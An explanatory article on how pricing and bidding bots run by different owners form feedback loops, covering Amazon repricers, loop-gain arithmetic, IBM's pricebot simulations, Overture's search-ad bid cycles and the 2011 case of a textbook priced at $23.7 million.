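# Runaway feedback between independently operated pricing and bidding bots

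## How two pricing bots form a loop

Many online sellers, advertisers and traders write a rule, such as "stay 2 percent below the cheapest rival", and let software set each price or bid. A repricer automatically changes a seller's listed price, usually in response to rivals' prices. An autobidder automatically changes an advertiser's or trader's bid in response to the state of an auction. When two such programs with different owners react to each other, every change by one causes a change by the other. The price can then climb without limit, fall to the lowest value the software permits, cycle, or stay at a level that neither owner chose.

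Documented cases range from search-ad auctions in 2002 to recent experiments with language models as sellers. In the best-known case, two repricing programs raised the price of a textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. The arithmetic behind most of these cases is short, and it is easier to follow if you know what the programs routinely do.

### What the bots read, compute and send

Many independent sellers may offer the same product on Amazon's marketplace, and Amazon publishes instructions for writing a repricer. According to its *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide*, the repricer subscribes to a notice that Amazon sends whenever one of the twenty cheapest offers for a product changes. Amazon's *Notification Type Values* adds that a changed price at another retailer also triggers the notice. For each offer, the repricer receives the price, the shipping charge, the seller's identity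 and whether Amazon ships the item, as shown in the documentation of Peddler, a software library for handling these notices. The repricer applies its owner's rule, sends the new price to Amazon and waits for the next notice. Two repricers form a loop because one seller's new price changes one of the twenty offers, so Amazon notifies the rival's repricer, and the rival's new price then triggers a notice to the first.

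The bots follow simple rules. Amazon offers sellers a free repricer. In *Competitive pricing is critical for success on Amazon*, Amazon staff member Manny explains that it can match a reference price or go above or below it by a chosen amount or percentage. The owner must set a floor, the lowest price the bot may set. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, a ceiling, the highest price the bot may set, is optional. If the owner leaves it out, Amazon keeps the price from rising far above recent prices. Amazon's *Manage automated pricing rules with SP-API* is firmer with developers who assign rules through their own software, and tells them to set limits before putting a product under a rule.

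Repricers react to rivals faster than they used to. They once had to keep checking for price changes, but in 2013 Amazon began sending them notifications, as ChannelX's *Amazon's New Subscriptions API and What it Means for You* (2013) reported. The repricing company SellerEngine promised its customers reactions within minutes instead of hours. Chen, Mislove and Wilson noted in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (2016) that Amazon allowed a seller one price update every 20 minutes, and that a new price could take 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's systems. Amazon now says the usual delay of its own repricing tool is under 15 minutes.

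Repricing bots are common enough that two can end up pricing the same product. Chen and colleagues followed 1,641 best-selling products for four months and looked for sellers whose prices tracked the lowest price, the second-lowest price or Amazon's own price. They found 543 sellers who were probably using repricing software. These made up 2.4 percent of all sellers in the data, but 38 percent of those who had changed the price of some product at least 20 times.

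Autobidders work in much the same way, but in auctions. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) describes an early one on Amazon's former auction site. A buyer gave it a minimum and a maximum bid, and it raised the bid in answer to each challenger until it won or reached the maximum. Two of these bidding against each other form an upward loop, which ends harmlessly near the lower of the two maximums. How strongly autobidders react to one another depends on the auction's rules. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the leader gains by cutting its bid to just above the runner-up's. In a second-price auction, the winner pays an amount set by the next-highest bid, so the leader doesn't have that reason to keep adjusting.

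### The Featured Offer and Fulfilment by Amazon

Amazon combines all offers for a product on one page and usually puts one of them, the Featured Offer, behind the main purchase button. Sellers still often call it the Buy Box, its former name. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 82 percent of sales on Amazon went through it, which explains why sellers pay for software that reacts in minutes.

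The cheapest offer does not always win. Amazon's *Maximize your sales potential with the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box)* also lists delivery speed, customer service and stock levels. When Chen and colleagues tried to predict the winner, the guess "whoever is cheapest" was right only 50 to 60 percent of the time. A statistical model that added ratings, feedback and a few other traits of the seller reached 75 to 85 percent even for products with many sellers. A seller with a long record of good feedback can therefore charge somewhat more than the cheapest rival and still sell, and a rule such as "the rival's price plus 10 percent" is quite sensible taken alone. (In July 2026 Amazon began to remove the performance test that sellers had to pass before their offers could compete; Amazon's *Updates to Featured Offer eligibility requirements* leaves the criteria for choosing among offers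 unchanged.)

With Fulfilment by Amazon (FBA), Amazon stores a seller's stock and ships orders, often before the seller has seen them. This removes a check on absurd prices, because sellers who pack their own parcels may notice one on the packing slip and cancel the order.

Buyers are also a check, since a person will normally not buy a $10 item listed at $10,000. An automated buyer, meaning software that can complete a purchase without a person's approval, may or may not reject that price. Such software already exists. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, discusses AI agents that search, negotiate and pay for their owners, and *Agentic markets* gives shopping systems built on Gemini and ChatGPT as examples.

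### The loop gain

Suppose seller A's repricer sets A's price at *a* times B's price, and seller B's repricer sets B's price at *b* times A's. If B starts at a price *p*, A moves to *ap* and B then moves to *abp*. One round, in which each bot has reacted once to the other, has multiplied the price by

*g* = *ab*

This factor is the loop gain. After *n* rounds B's price is *p* × *g*ⁿ.

If the gain is above 1, the price grows exponentially. This can happen even when one multiplier is below 1, meaning that one seller always undercuts the other, as long as the other seller's markup outweighs the undercut. The textbook's multipliers, for example, were about 0.998 and 1.27. If the gain is below 1, the price shrinks by the same proportion every round until it reaches a price floor, or one cent if nobody has set a floor.

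When the gain is exactly 1, the two bots hold any price they are given, because nothing in their rules favours one price over another. This happens when the bots match each other's prices, or when one charges 20 percent less than its rival and the other charges 25 percent more, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If one of two matching sellers types $3 instead of $30, both will charge $3 from then on. Correcting one listing by hand may not help, because the outcome depends on which bot runs next. The rival's bot may follow the corrected price up, or the owner's own bot may go back down to $3.

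The time the loop needs to multiply a price by a factor *X* follows from setting *g*ⁿ equal to *X* and solving for *n*:

time = length of a round × ln *X* / ln *g*

In an invented example, A undercuts B by 4 percent (*a* = 0.96) and B charges 25 percent more than A (*b* = 1.25), so the gain is *ab* = 1.2. B starts at $10, and both bots run once a day.

| Day | A's price | B's price |
|---|---|---|
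| 1 | $9.60 | $12.00 |
| 2 | $11.52 | $14.40 |
| 10 | $49.53 | $61.92 |
| 20 | $306.70 | $383.38 |
| 38 | $8,165 | $10,207 |

For a thousandfold rise, the formula gives ln 1000 / ln 1.2, or about 38 rounds. That takes more than five weeks at one round a day, during which somebody might check the prices, but only nine and a half hours at one round every 15 minutes, so it could happen overnight.

A single limit anywhere in the loop stops both prices from rising indefinitely. If A has a ceiling of $50, A's price stops at $50 and B's stops at $62.50, even though B's owner never set a ceiling.

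Many sellers undercut by a fixed amount instead of a percentage. If A goes 10 cents below B and B matches A, the price falls by 10 cents a round. When one bot uses a fixed amount and the other a percentage, the direction of prices can depend on where they start. Suppose A charges $1 less than B, and B charges 25 percent more than A. If B starts at $5, A charges $4 and B stays at $5. If B starts higher, both prices climb, and if B starts lower, both fall. The same two programs can therefore produce a runaway on one product and a collapse on another.

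Some rules also set a price at which undercutting stops. Suppose two bots undercut each other from $20 in steps of 10 cents, and one is set to return to $20 once the price reaches $12. The other then undercuts it at $19.90, and the descent begins again. This produces a sawtooth cycle, in which many small changes in one direction are followed by a sudden jump back, and here it repeats about every 80 steps. Bids can follow the reverse pattern, rising gradually and then dropping suddenly, as they did at the search-ad company Overture from 2002.

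### Why neither owner sees the loop

Suppose both owners check their listings on day 20 of the example. A's owner sees a price of $306.70 and finds in the log that B was charging $319.48 when the bot set that price. The bot undercut B by 4 percent, as instructed. B's owner sees $383.38, which is 25 percent above A's price, also as instructed. Neither log contains an error. The fault is that the product *ab* is greater than 1, and each owner knows only one of the two factors.

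Ordinary testing against a fixed rival price would not reveal the loop, because each bot would change its own price once and stop. The loop needs a rival that reacts. At the time of Chen and colleagues' study, Amazon's price feed gave sellers the competing prices without the competitors' names, so a repricer that relied on the feed could not directly detect that it was responding to the same seller repeatedly.

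A shared fault can look like a loop from outside. It is one error in a tool or data feed that makes many separately owned bots go wrong together. Companies such as Feedvisor and RepricerExpress sell repricing by subscription to many sellers, so a bad update at one of them could misprice the stock of sellers who do not compete with each other. A thought experiment helps distinguish the two cases. If one bot in a two-bot loop were frozen, the other would make at most one more move. Under a shared fault, the remaining bots would keep mispricing because each is working from the same bad input.

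Learned collusion can also look like a runaway loop. It occurs when programs that adjust their prices according to the profit they earn reach high prices and keep them there, without any agreement between their owners. Those prices last because they are profitable, whereas a runaway price soon exceeds what any customer would pay and earns nothing. The two are harder to tell apart when a pair of bots is stuck at a gain of 1, because bots that match each other's prices may happen to hold a high, very profitable price. Price records alone will not always show whether the bots learned that price or inherited it.

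### The IBM "pricebots"

IBM researchers at the new Institute for Advanced Commerce simulated markets of this kind in the late 1990s, when hardly any real ones existed. They called the programs that set prices "pricebots" and the programs that would compare prices for shoppers "shopbots."

*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) models a market with five sellers and 1,000 buyers. The item costs each seller 0.5 to make and is worth 1 to every buyer. Three quarters of the buyers go to the cheapest seller, and the rest pick a seller at random. In the main experiment, every seller used a "myoptimal" (myopically optimal) rule, choosing the price that would earn it the most right away, assuming that no rival would respond.

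The sellers undercut one another in steps of 0.002, from 1 down to about 0.53. Then one of them jumped back to 1, the others followed, and the descent started over. A seller who charges 1 still gets a fifth of the random buyers, or 5 percent of the market, at a margin of 0.5, which gives it a profit of 0.025 per sale in the whole market. The cheapest seller gets 80 percent of the market, but at a price of 0.53125 its margin is only 0.03125, so its profit is also 0.025. Below this price, a seller earns more by returning to 1 and giving up the bargain hunters. The five sellers produce this cycle without being programmed to, because they all follow the same rule, which ignores their rivals' next move.

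In their 2000 survey, Kephart and colleagues also describe a market in which the sellers' products differed in quality. In that market, the same rule led to cyclical price wars if buyers were sensitive enough to price.

A cruder rule gave the opposite result. "Derivative followers" ignored their rivals and kept moving their price in the same direction until profit fell, then reversed. Five of them drifted up to nearly the monopoly price and earned 0.084 each, compared with 0.052 for the undercutters and 0.10 for a perfect cartel. Greenwald and Kephart called this tacit collusion, since the programs never communicated. But it was fragile. In the survey's slightly different version of the market with identical products, Kephart and colleagues found that a lone undercutter among four derivative followers earned 0.069, while a fifth derivative follower would have earned 0.039. Every seller therefore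 had a reason to switch to undercutting, but when all of them did, they earned only 0.034 each.

The survey also reports tests of Q-learning, a technique in which a program estimates from experience how much profit each price will bring, now and later. Q-learning damped the price cycle and left buyers with higher prices. Two Q-learners still had price wars, but these were very short, and prices never fell below 0.44 in a market where a monopolist would charge 0.5. Both Q-learners earned more than two undercutters did.

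These simulations predicted the sawtooth and the collusion, but they could not have produced an upward spiral. A myoptimal seller always charges either the most that buyers will pay or slightly less than some rival, so no price could rise above what the item was worth to buyers. Pricing this way requires full knowledge of demand, which the researchers thought real sellers would rarely have. A rule such as "1.25 times the rival's price" ignores demand, so it sets no such limit.

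Kephart and colleagues also warned of problems beyond those in their simulations. Whoever repriced fastest earned most, so they expected sellers to compete to reprice ever faster, with their programs sending shopbots so many price requests that human shoppers' queries would be a small fraction of the load. The bookseller Books.com already waited until a customer asked for a book, then looked up the price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and set its own slightly lower. If Borders did the same, the researchers pointed out, a query from Books.com would make Borders query Books.com in turn, and the result could be "an endless pricing loop". They suggested that booksellers instead bid against each other in an auction for each customer. They also wanted pricing programs tested in simulation before release, and thought it "imprudent to use the world's economy as an experimental testbed".

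## Search-ad bidding at Overture, 2002 to 2005

Overture sold the paid results that appeared on Yahoo!, MSN and other search pages. The company launched in 1998 as GoTo.com and became part of Yahoo! in 2003. An advertiser chose a search term, or keyword, and bid the amount it would pay for each click on its ad. According to Overture's *Form 10-K* (2003), its annual report for 2002, the company ranked ads from highest bid to lowest, and advertisers could look up their rivals' bids. Partner sites usually showed only the top three to five ads, so an advertiser could lose much of its traffic after a small drop in rank.

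Until mid-2002 every advertiser paid what it had bid, as in a first-price auction, and many continued to do so afterwards. But this auction never closed. An advertiser could raise or lower its bid at any time, and a higher bid cost nothing until somebody clicked. (Bots that later bid for places on the Ethereum blockchain had to pay even when they lost.)

Under these rules, advertisers could easily overpay. The Los Angeles Business Journal's *Overture's Dominance of Industry Faces Big Threats* describes GMAC Insurance paying $5.58 a click for second place on "auto insurance" while Esurance, in third place, paid $3.07. GMAC could have kept its place for $3.08. Several companies sold software that closed such gaps, and *Overture approved Bid Managers* (Scott, 2002) lists four services that Overture had approved.

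*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) describes how such an autobidder worked. The owner entered the most that a click was worth. The program then raised the bid in steps of $0.01 until the ad reached the highest place available within that maximum. It also lowered the bid when a smaller one would keep the same place. For example, if the ad was first at $0.80 and the next bid was $0.60, the program cut its bid to $0.61. If a rival had bid more than the owner's maximum, the program cut its bid to one cent above the third-place bid, which kept the ad second for less money.

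### The sawtooth, one cent at a time

Each of these rules saves its owner money, but when two programs follow them, their bids never settle. In Edelman and Ostrovsky's example, a click is worth $0.60 to advertiser A and $0.80 to advertiser B, and the minimum bid is $0.05. A bids $0.60, and B takes the top place with $0.61. A will not pay more than a click is worth to it, and any bid below B's keeps it in second place, so it drops to $0.05. B can now hold the top place for $0.06, so it lowers its bid to that amount. A then bids $0.07 to take the top place.

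| Move | A's bid | B's bid | Top place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.60 | none | A |
| 2 | $0.60 | $0.61 | B |
| 3 | $0.05 | $0.61 | B |
| 4 | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |
| 5 | $0.07 | $0.06 | A |
| 6 | $0.07 | $0.08 | B |
| … | … | … | … |
| 58 | $0.59 | $0.60 | B |
| 59 | $0.05 | $0.60 | B |
| 60 | $0.05 | $0.06 | B |

The bids after move 60 are the same as after move 4, so each cycle consists of 54 one-cent raises and two large cuts, 56 moves in all. The bids climb linearly because every raise is the same size.

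The bids never go much above A's maximum. On Amazon's old auction site, a contest between two autobidders ended when one reached its maximum, because bids in an ordinary open auction can only go up. At Overture, the losing program could cut its bid, which led to another round of rising bids.

Yahoo! gave Edelman and Ostrovsky a record of all bids in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. They plot the top bids for one keyword over 14 hours on July 18, 2002. Two advertisers' bids climb together until one advertiser reaches its maximum and cuts its bid to just above the third-place bid. The other advertiser follows it down, and the climb resumes. A second plot shows the same sawtooth repeating over a week, at somewhat uneven intervals. Edelman and Ostrovsky found the pattern for most keywords and in most of the year.

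In *Price Cycles in Online Advertising Auctions*, Zhang and Feng (2005) measured the bid changes for one keyword in the same period. During a climb, the median change was a rise of 2 cents over the advertiser's own previous bid, as you would expect if two bidders took turns outbidding each other by a cent. At the end of a climb, the median cut was 21 cents.

It is less clear whose software took the one-cent steps. Edelman and Ostrovsky attribute them to Overture's own autobidder and "possibly" to outside developers' programs, but accounts from the time make the outside programs more likely. Overture introduced its own tool, Auto Bidding, in late June 2002. According to ClickZ's *Overture Says Forget CPC, What's Your ROI?*, the tool charged an advertiser a penny more than the maximum of the advertiser below, so it reached that price in one jump. In the WebmasterWorld forum thread *I think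 there is a flaw in Overture's AutoBid Tool Logic*, an advertiser replying to damageinc (2002) blamed separate bid-management software for the "one cent tit-for-tat" that dragged out bidding wars. The cycles also predate Auto Bidding. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (Zhang and Feng, 2011) shows them in data from the first two weeks of January 2002. Outside programs, and people changing bids by hand, probably produced much of the pattern.

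### Who lost money

With a single ad place, the loss to the platform is easy to calculate. Let *V* be the lower of the two advertisers' valuations and *m* the minimum bid. In the first-price auction the winning bid climbs from *m* to *V* and falls back. If it spends equal time at each step, the average revenue per click is

(*V* + *m*) / 2

In a second-price auction, where each advertiser can safely bid its full valuation, the winner pays *V*. If *V* is 60 cents and the minimum bid is 5 cents, the cycle brings in 32.5 cents a click and the second-price auction brings in 60 cents, so the cycle loses the platform almost half of its potential revenue.

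Overture sold several places on a page, however, and with several places the comparison can go the other way. Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with what it might have earned from a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser for the clicks that its presence takes from the others. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) gives an example in which two places draw 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. If the $10 advertiser left, the $4 advertiser would move up and gain 100 clicks, worth $400. The $2 advertiser would enter the page and also gain 100 clicks, worth $200. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $600 an hour. An advertiser cannot lower this charge by understating its own valuation, so its best strategy is to bid what a click is worth to it.

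To estimate VCG revenue, Edelman and Ostrovsky needed to know what a click was worth to each advertiser. They assumed that nobody bids more than that, and used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its valuation for the week. They also assumed that everybody would bid truthfully in the VCG auction and that all ads for a keyword were equally attractive. An ad in second place got 77.7 percent as many clicks as one in first place, an ad in tenth place got 7.8 percent, and ads further down got none. They did not know how many people searched for each keyword, but that number cancels out when one revenue is divided by the other.

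The table gives estimated VCG revenue as a multiple of actual revenue. "Popular" keywords are those with at least ten bidders on average.

| | All keywords | Popular keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| Average | 0.66 | 1.07 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 1.13 |

On a typical keyword, the VCG auction would have earned a third less than Overture's sawtooth, and on a popular one about 7 percent more. The likely reason is that VCG charges depend on how many rivals an advertiser displaces. In the earlier example, A and B are the only bidders for two places. B's charge covers only the clicks A loses by being second instead of first, about 22 in every 100, while A displaces nobody and pays the minimum. For every 100 clicks on the top ad, the VCG auction earns roughly $21 from the two of them. The sawtooth earns about $58, because both advertisers pay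 their own bids, which average more than 30 cents. On a page with ten or more bidders, each ad pushes several others down a place, and its VCG charge includes all of their losses.

Edelman and Ostrovsky think the figure for popular keywords matters more, since keywords tend to attract more bidders over time. They also call their estimates lower bounds, because an advertiser's highest bid in a week may be well below what a click is worth to it. But two of their other assumptions push the estimates up. They computed Overture's actual revenue as if every advertiser paid one cent more than the next bid, although those who had entered a fixed bid paid the full amount. And Edelman and colleagues point out that advertisers who were used to bidding less than a click was worth to them might have continued to do so under new rules.

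Overture's revenue in 2002 was $667.7 million, according to MediaPost's *company profile overture*. If the 7 percent is right and half of that revenue came from popular keywords (Edelman and Ostrovsky did not have the breakdown), the loss would be about $23 million a year. On keywords with few bidders, though, Overture probably earned more from the sawtooth than it would have from a VCG auction.

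The sawtooth more certainly hurt the advertiser who valued the top place most. B would pay more for that place than A would but holds it only half the time, and would hold it even less with a third bidder. The waste in this example is modest. Whenever A is on top instead of B, the two advertisers together lose about $4.50 of roughly $127 in value per 100 clicks on the top ad. Edelman and Ostrovsky also count the money and time that advertisers spent on bidding software and consultants as waste. They suspect that searchers lost a little too, if the advertiser who would pay most for a click tended to have the most relevant site.

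### Maximum bids and second-price rules

The owners' maximum bids stopped each climb, so no Overture bid rose to millions of dollars. The maximums could still be high. In damageinc's thread, an advertiser called WebGuerrilla recalled bidding wars with a couple of competitors that usually reached $15 a click by the end of the day.

Overture also limited how often outside programs could change a bid. Forum users replying to redzone's *Auto bidding coming to Overture* (2002) said the limit had been six changes a day and that Overture had just raised it to 24 for some approved services. At 24 changes a day for each program, the 56-move cycle in the table would take about 28 hours. Such a limit slows the cycle but doesn't change either advertiser's reasons to raise and cut bids. Edelman and Ostrovsky considered it as a remedy but doubted that it would work. They also feared that it would keep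 advertisers from reacting to real changes in demand and might help them collude.

Google removed one of those reasons in February 2002, when it introduced a version of AdWords in which every advertiser on the page, not only the top one, automatically paid just enough to stay above the next. Economists call this a generalized second-price auction.

Edelman and colleagues illustrate the change in incentives with three advertisers who value a click at $10, $4 and $2. Under first-price rules, the $4 advertiser bids $2.01 to be sure of a place. The $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 for the top place, the $4 advertiser answers with $2.03, and there is no pair of bids at which both would want to stop. Under second-price rules, the three can bid $10, $4 and $2 and leave their bids alone. The $10 advertiser pays about $4 a click and makes roughly $1,200 an hour in profit. It would gain nothing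 by bidding $4.01 instead, because its own bid does not set its price, and dropping to second place would cut its profit to about $800. The $4 advertiser could take the top place only by paying $10 for clicks worth $4.

Bidding one's true valuation is not always best under these rules. If the second place in the example drew more than 150 clicks an hour instead of 100, the $10 advertiser would earn more by bidding under $4 and taking it. A VCG auction would remove this temptation as well. Edelman and colleagues suggest that the search companies did not adopt one because it is hard to explain to advertisers and earns less from the same set of bids. (Display advertising has since gone back to first-price rules.)

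Overture moved to second-price rules in stages. Auto Bidding gave advertisers second-price treatment, but it was optional, and the annual report for 2002 still lists both ways of bidding. That may be why sawtooth patterns remained common in the data up to June 2003. According to Edelman and colleagues, Overture had adopted the second-price auction by 2005.

Advertisers noticed a problem with Auto Bidding on its first day. One of them, damageinc, considered a case in which A's maximum was $1.00, B's was $0.99, and a third advertiser bid $0.05. Damageinc thought that either A and B would chase each other between $0.06 and $1.00 "for eternity", or A would be stuck paying $1.00 while B paid $0.06. When damageinc telephoned Overture, the company confirmed that A would be stuck paying $1.00.

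Something like this happened to WebGuerrilla's competitor, which set a maximum of $15.00. WebGuerrilla could see that figure and set $14.99. The daily bidding war stopped. WebGuerrilla's ad stayed in second place all day at half its former average cost, while the competitor, under the tool's rules, owed $15.00 for every click. Another advertiser in the thread reported that a client's usual five-day budget had run out in three hours after a rival set a maximum of $50 on many phrases. These are anecdotes from annoyed advertisers, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. Auto Bidding could replace a bidding cycle with a fixed price that disadvantaged one of the two advertisers.

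### How far the cycles stopped

By 2005 both Google and Yahoo! used second-price rules. If advertisers had settled on stable bids, the same ad should have stayed on top for long periods. To check whether bids were stable, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the ads for ten keywords on both sites about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4, 2005. The median time an ad kept the top place was 14 minutes on each site.

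On Yahoo!, two websites competing for "mesothelioma", a cancer caused by asbestos, took the top place from each other 14 times in about three hours, and neither held it for more than 21 minutes. For "arthritis" on Google, StudyForKneePain.com held the top place for up to 16 hours at a time. A rival took it seven times but each time had lost it by the next check. Edelman and Ostrovsky infer that StudyForKneePain.com used a fast program and that the rival used a slow one or changed its bids by hand.

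The 14-minute figure, however, overstates how quickly the top ad typically changed. It is the median of all spells at the top, so a keyword whose top ad changed hundreds of times counts for far more than one whose top ad rarely changed. Travelocity held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo! for the entire period, and that counts as a single spell. When the median is calculated separately for each keyword, it was 21 minutes or less for seven of the ten keywords on Google but for only three on Yahoo!, where it was at least an hour and a half for the other seven. Edelman and Ostrovsky also had only the rankings, not the bids, and they acknowledge that the changes might have a technical cause. On Google, an obvious candidate is the ranking formula, which multiplied the bid by the share of viewers who clicked, because that share can change while the bids stay the same.

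Zhang and Feng's 2011 model gives a reason to expect cycles under both kinds of auction, even among advertisers who bid sensibly and look ahead. Two advertisers take turns changing their bids, and each considers the rival's latest bid and all its own future profits. Under first-price rules, they outbid each other by the smallest step until the bids reach a certain level. The advertiser with the higher valuation then jumps to the most that the other would pay for the top place. The other drops to the minimum, the higher-valuation advertiser lowers its bid too, and the climb starts again.

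Cycles become less likely as the two valuations move apart, or as the two places become more alike. In the earlier example, B could end the contest by permanently bidding $0.60, which would leave it 20 cents of profit per click. Taking second place at the minimum bid would earn it 75 cents a click on 77.7 percent as many clicks, equivalent to about 58 cents per top-place click, so holding the top place permanently is a poor choice for B. In an example from Zhang and Feng's 2005 paper, the valuations are $30 and $1, and second place gets 70 percent as many clicks. The stronger advertiser makes $29 a click by bidding $1 for the top place, but the equivalent of only about $21 per top-place click by taking second. It therefore stays on top, and there is no cycle.

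Under second-price rules, the model needs the further assumption that an advertiser choosing between equally profitable bids will pick the one that costs its rival most. If the top bid is $5 and the second is $3, the second advertiser can raise its bid to $4 at no cost to itself, and the top advertiser then pays a dollar more per click. Raising the bid is worthwhile if the rival has a daily budget, because the top place becomes cheap once that budget runs out. When the two advertisers' valuations are close, the top advertiser eventually finds its place too expensive and drops its bid to the minimum, and the climb begins again. When the valuations are far apart, the top advertiser stays and pays the inflated price. Zhang and Feng acknowledge that this result is less robust than the first-price one and that the game may have other equilibria, including stable ones.

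The evidence came from one keyword in each kind of auction. At Overture, 49 advertisers made 1,800 bid changes on the keyword in 2002. Sorting the bids into climbs and collapses with a statistical model gave about 17 rising bids for every drop and a cycle of about 29 hours. The data for the other keyword came from the Chinese search engine Baidu, which used second-price rules, and covered April to July 2009. The model gave about seven rising bids for every drop in that data and a cycle of under eight hours. Baidu's data included a bid only when somebody clicked an ad, so some changes are missing.

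Two keywords are too few to show how common such cycles were, and Zhang and Feng say that their estimates are "by no means a proof of the theory". They also doubt that autobidders explain everything they found, because autobidders usually check a keyword at fixed intervals and the times between bids were irregular. If they are right, people can produce this cycle without software, and a pair of programs mainly makes it faster and keeps it going around the clock.

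There is broader evidence that advertisers pushed up their rivals' costs, a tactic known as bid jamming. Kitts and LeBlanc, who collected data on Overture auctions in November 2003, describe an automatic rule called GapJammer that sets a bid one cent below the next-higher bid. In *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, Ganchev, Kulesza and colleagues looked for signs of the tactic in Yahoo!'s auctions in late 2006. In their example, three advertisers bid $1.00, $0.75 and $0.60. If the middle advertiser raises its bid to $0.99, it still pays $0.61, but the top advertiser's price rises from $0.76 to $1.00.

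Among travel-related auctions with at least 19 bids, the third-highest bid was within a cent of the second-highest in about a quarter of cases. Gaps that small were more common in the real auctions than in simulated ones where advertisers bid independently. Ganchev and colleagues saw each auction only once, so they could not tell whether the bids were moving. They also mention innocent explanations, such as an advertiser bidding one cent above the next bid down so that nobody can jam it.

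## The $23.7 million textbook, 2011

Overture's advertisers each entered a maximum bid, so their bids always stopped rising. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers apparently set no limit on their prices. Michael Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) describes how a researcher in his biology laboratory at Berkeley tried to buy a spare copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*. The book, a standard work on how fruit flies develop, was published in 1992 and had gone out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, from $35.54, and two new ones. One seller, profnath, was asking $1,730,045.91 for a new copy. The other, bordeebook, was asking $2,198,177.95, according to Wired's *How A Book About Flies Came To Be Priced $24 Million* (2011).

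Eisen first suspected that a graduate student was playing a joke. But both sellers were substantial businesses, with more than 8,000 customer ratings for one and 125,000 for the other, and the prices looked computer-generated. The next day both copies cost nearly $2.8 million, and the gap between them had shrunk from more than $400,000 to less than $5,000. By the end of that day bordeebook had raised its price again, to $3,536,675.57, which was 1.270589 times profnath's, the same ratio as on the first day.

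Eisen kept watching the prices from April 8 to April 18, according to a CNN report reposted by World Latest News Update as *Amazon seller lists book at $23,698,655.93* (2011). Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. This cycle repeated every day until the prices peaked.

### Ten rounds in ten days

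Eisen inferred both rules from the prices alone, without seeing either seller's software. The arithmetic is a good check on the inference. The loop gain is

*g* = 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The table starts from the two prices that the laboratory first saw and applies the two rules in turn.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
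| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 5 | $5,680,526 | $7,217,614 |
| 10 | $18,651,741 | $23,698,697 |

The real peak was $23,698,655.93, so after ten rounds the calculation is off by $41. Rounding in the two multipliers easily accounts for that. A price typed in by hand during the ten days would almost certainly have caused a much larger error, so the programs seem to have run entirely by themselves.

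At this gain the price doubled about every 2.9 days. Nobody recorded how the climb began. If it started from $134.97, which was bordeebook's price after the episode ended, it would have taken about 51 rounds to reach the peak. About 41 of those would have passed before anyone in the laboratory looked at the page, which puts the start in late February. Halving the assumed starting price would make the start only three days earlier.

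The pace was slow because profnath changed its price once a day. If bordeebook's program had reacted instantly instead of after several hours, there would still have been one round a day. If both programs had repriced every 20 minutes, the limit that Chen and colleagues later reported for Amazon, the 51 rounds would have taken 17 hours. At one round a minute, the book's price would have gone from $134.97 to $23.7 million in 51 minutes and reached about $212 million after an hour.

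A markup far smaller than bordeebook's 27 percent would also have caused a runaway. Because profnath undercut by only 0.17 percent, any markup above about 0.17 percent would have pushed the gain over 1. To cancel the 27 percent markup, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent. The used copies at $35.54 did not hold the prices down, presumably because both programs looked only at new copies.

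Victor Rosenman, head of the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that the case surprised him and that leaving out price limits was "a very basic mistake." Feedvisor had an obvious interest in calling the problem easy to avoid, but the arithmetic supports Rosenman, because a ceiling on either seller's price would have limited both.

Readers discussing the case in MetaFilter's *Your price is lifting mine higher* (2011) proposed another remedy, that Amazon add a few cents to its commission for every price change. This would probably not have helped here, because Amazon would collect the charge only when the book sold, and even 51 changes would have cost each seller no more than a few dollars.

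### Why charge more than a rival?

Presumably profnath had a new copy and wanted it to be the cheapest by as little as possible. It is harder to see why bordeebook would always want its copy to cost more than the only other new one.

Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and pass it on, so it had to charge more than profnath. At the prices after the reset, it would have paid $106.23 and charged $134.97, leaving $28.74 for postage, Amazon's fees and profit. Some customers might accept the higher price because bordeebook had about 15 times as many ratings as profnath.

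This is a guess about bordeebook, but some people do list other sellers' books in this way, and booksellers call them "bookjackers". In a discussion published by IOBA, an association of online booksellers, Stephen Clauser of Arroyo Seco Books said he had raised the shipping charge on a $30 book to about $75 in exasperation and called it a "reseller processing fee".

If Eisen is right, bordeebook also had a reason not to cap its price. If it had set a cap of $200 and profnath's price had then risen to $300, an order would have obliged bordeebook to buy the book for $300 and sell it for $200. A seller without stock would do better with a rule that withdraws its offer once the other copy passes a certain price.

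Dan Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, gives a different reason for pricing above a rival. Gregory works for Between the Covers, a rare-book dealer that prices its stock by hand, and describes the habits of sellers who know little about books. Such a seller, seeing a copy at $50, might ask $49 to look like a bargain, or $55 to suggest a better copy or a better class of bookseller. Software can apply either trick to thousands of titles several times a day. On this account, bordeebook could have owned the book all along. Gregory's evidence comes from watching the market, not from using such programs.

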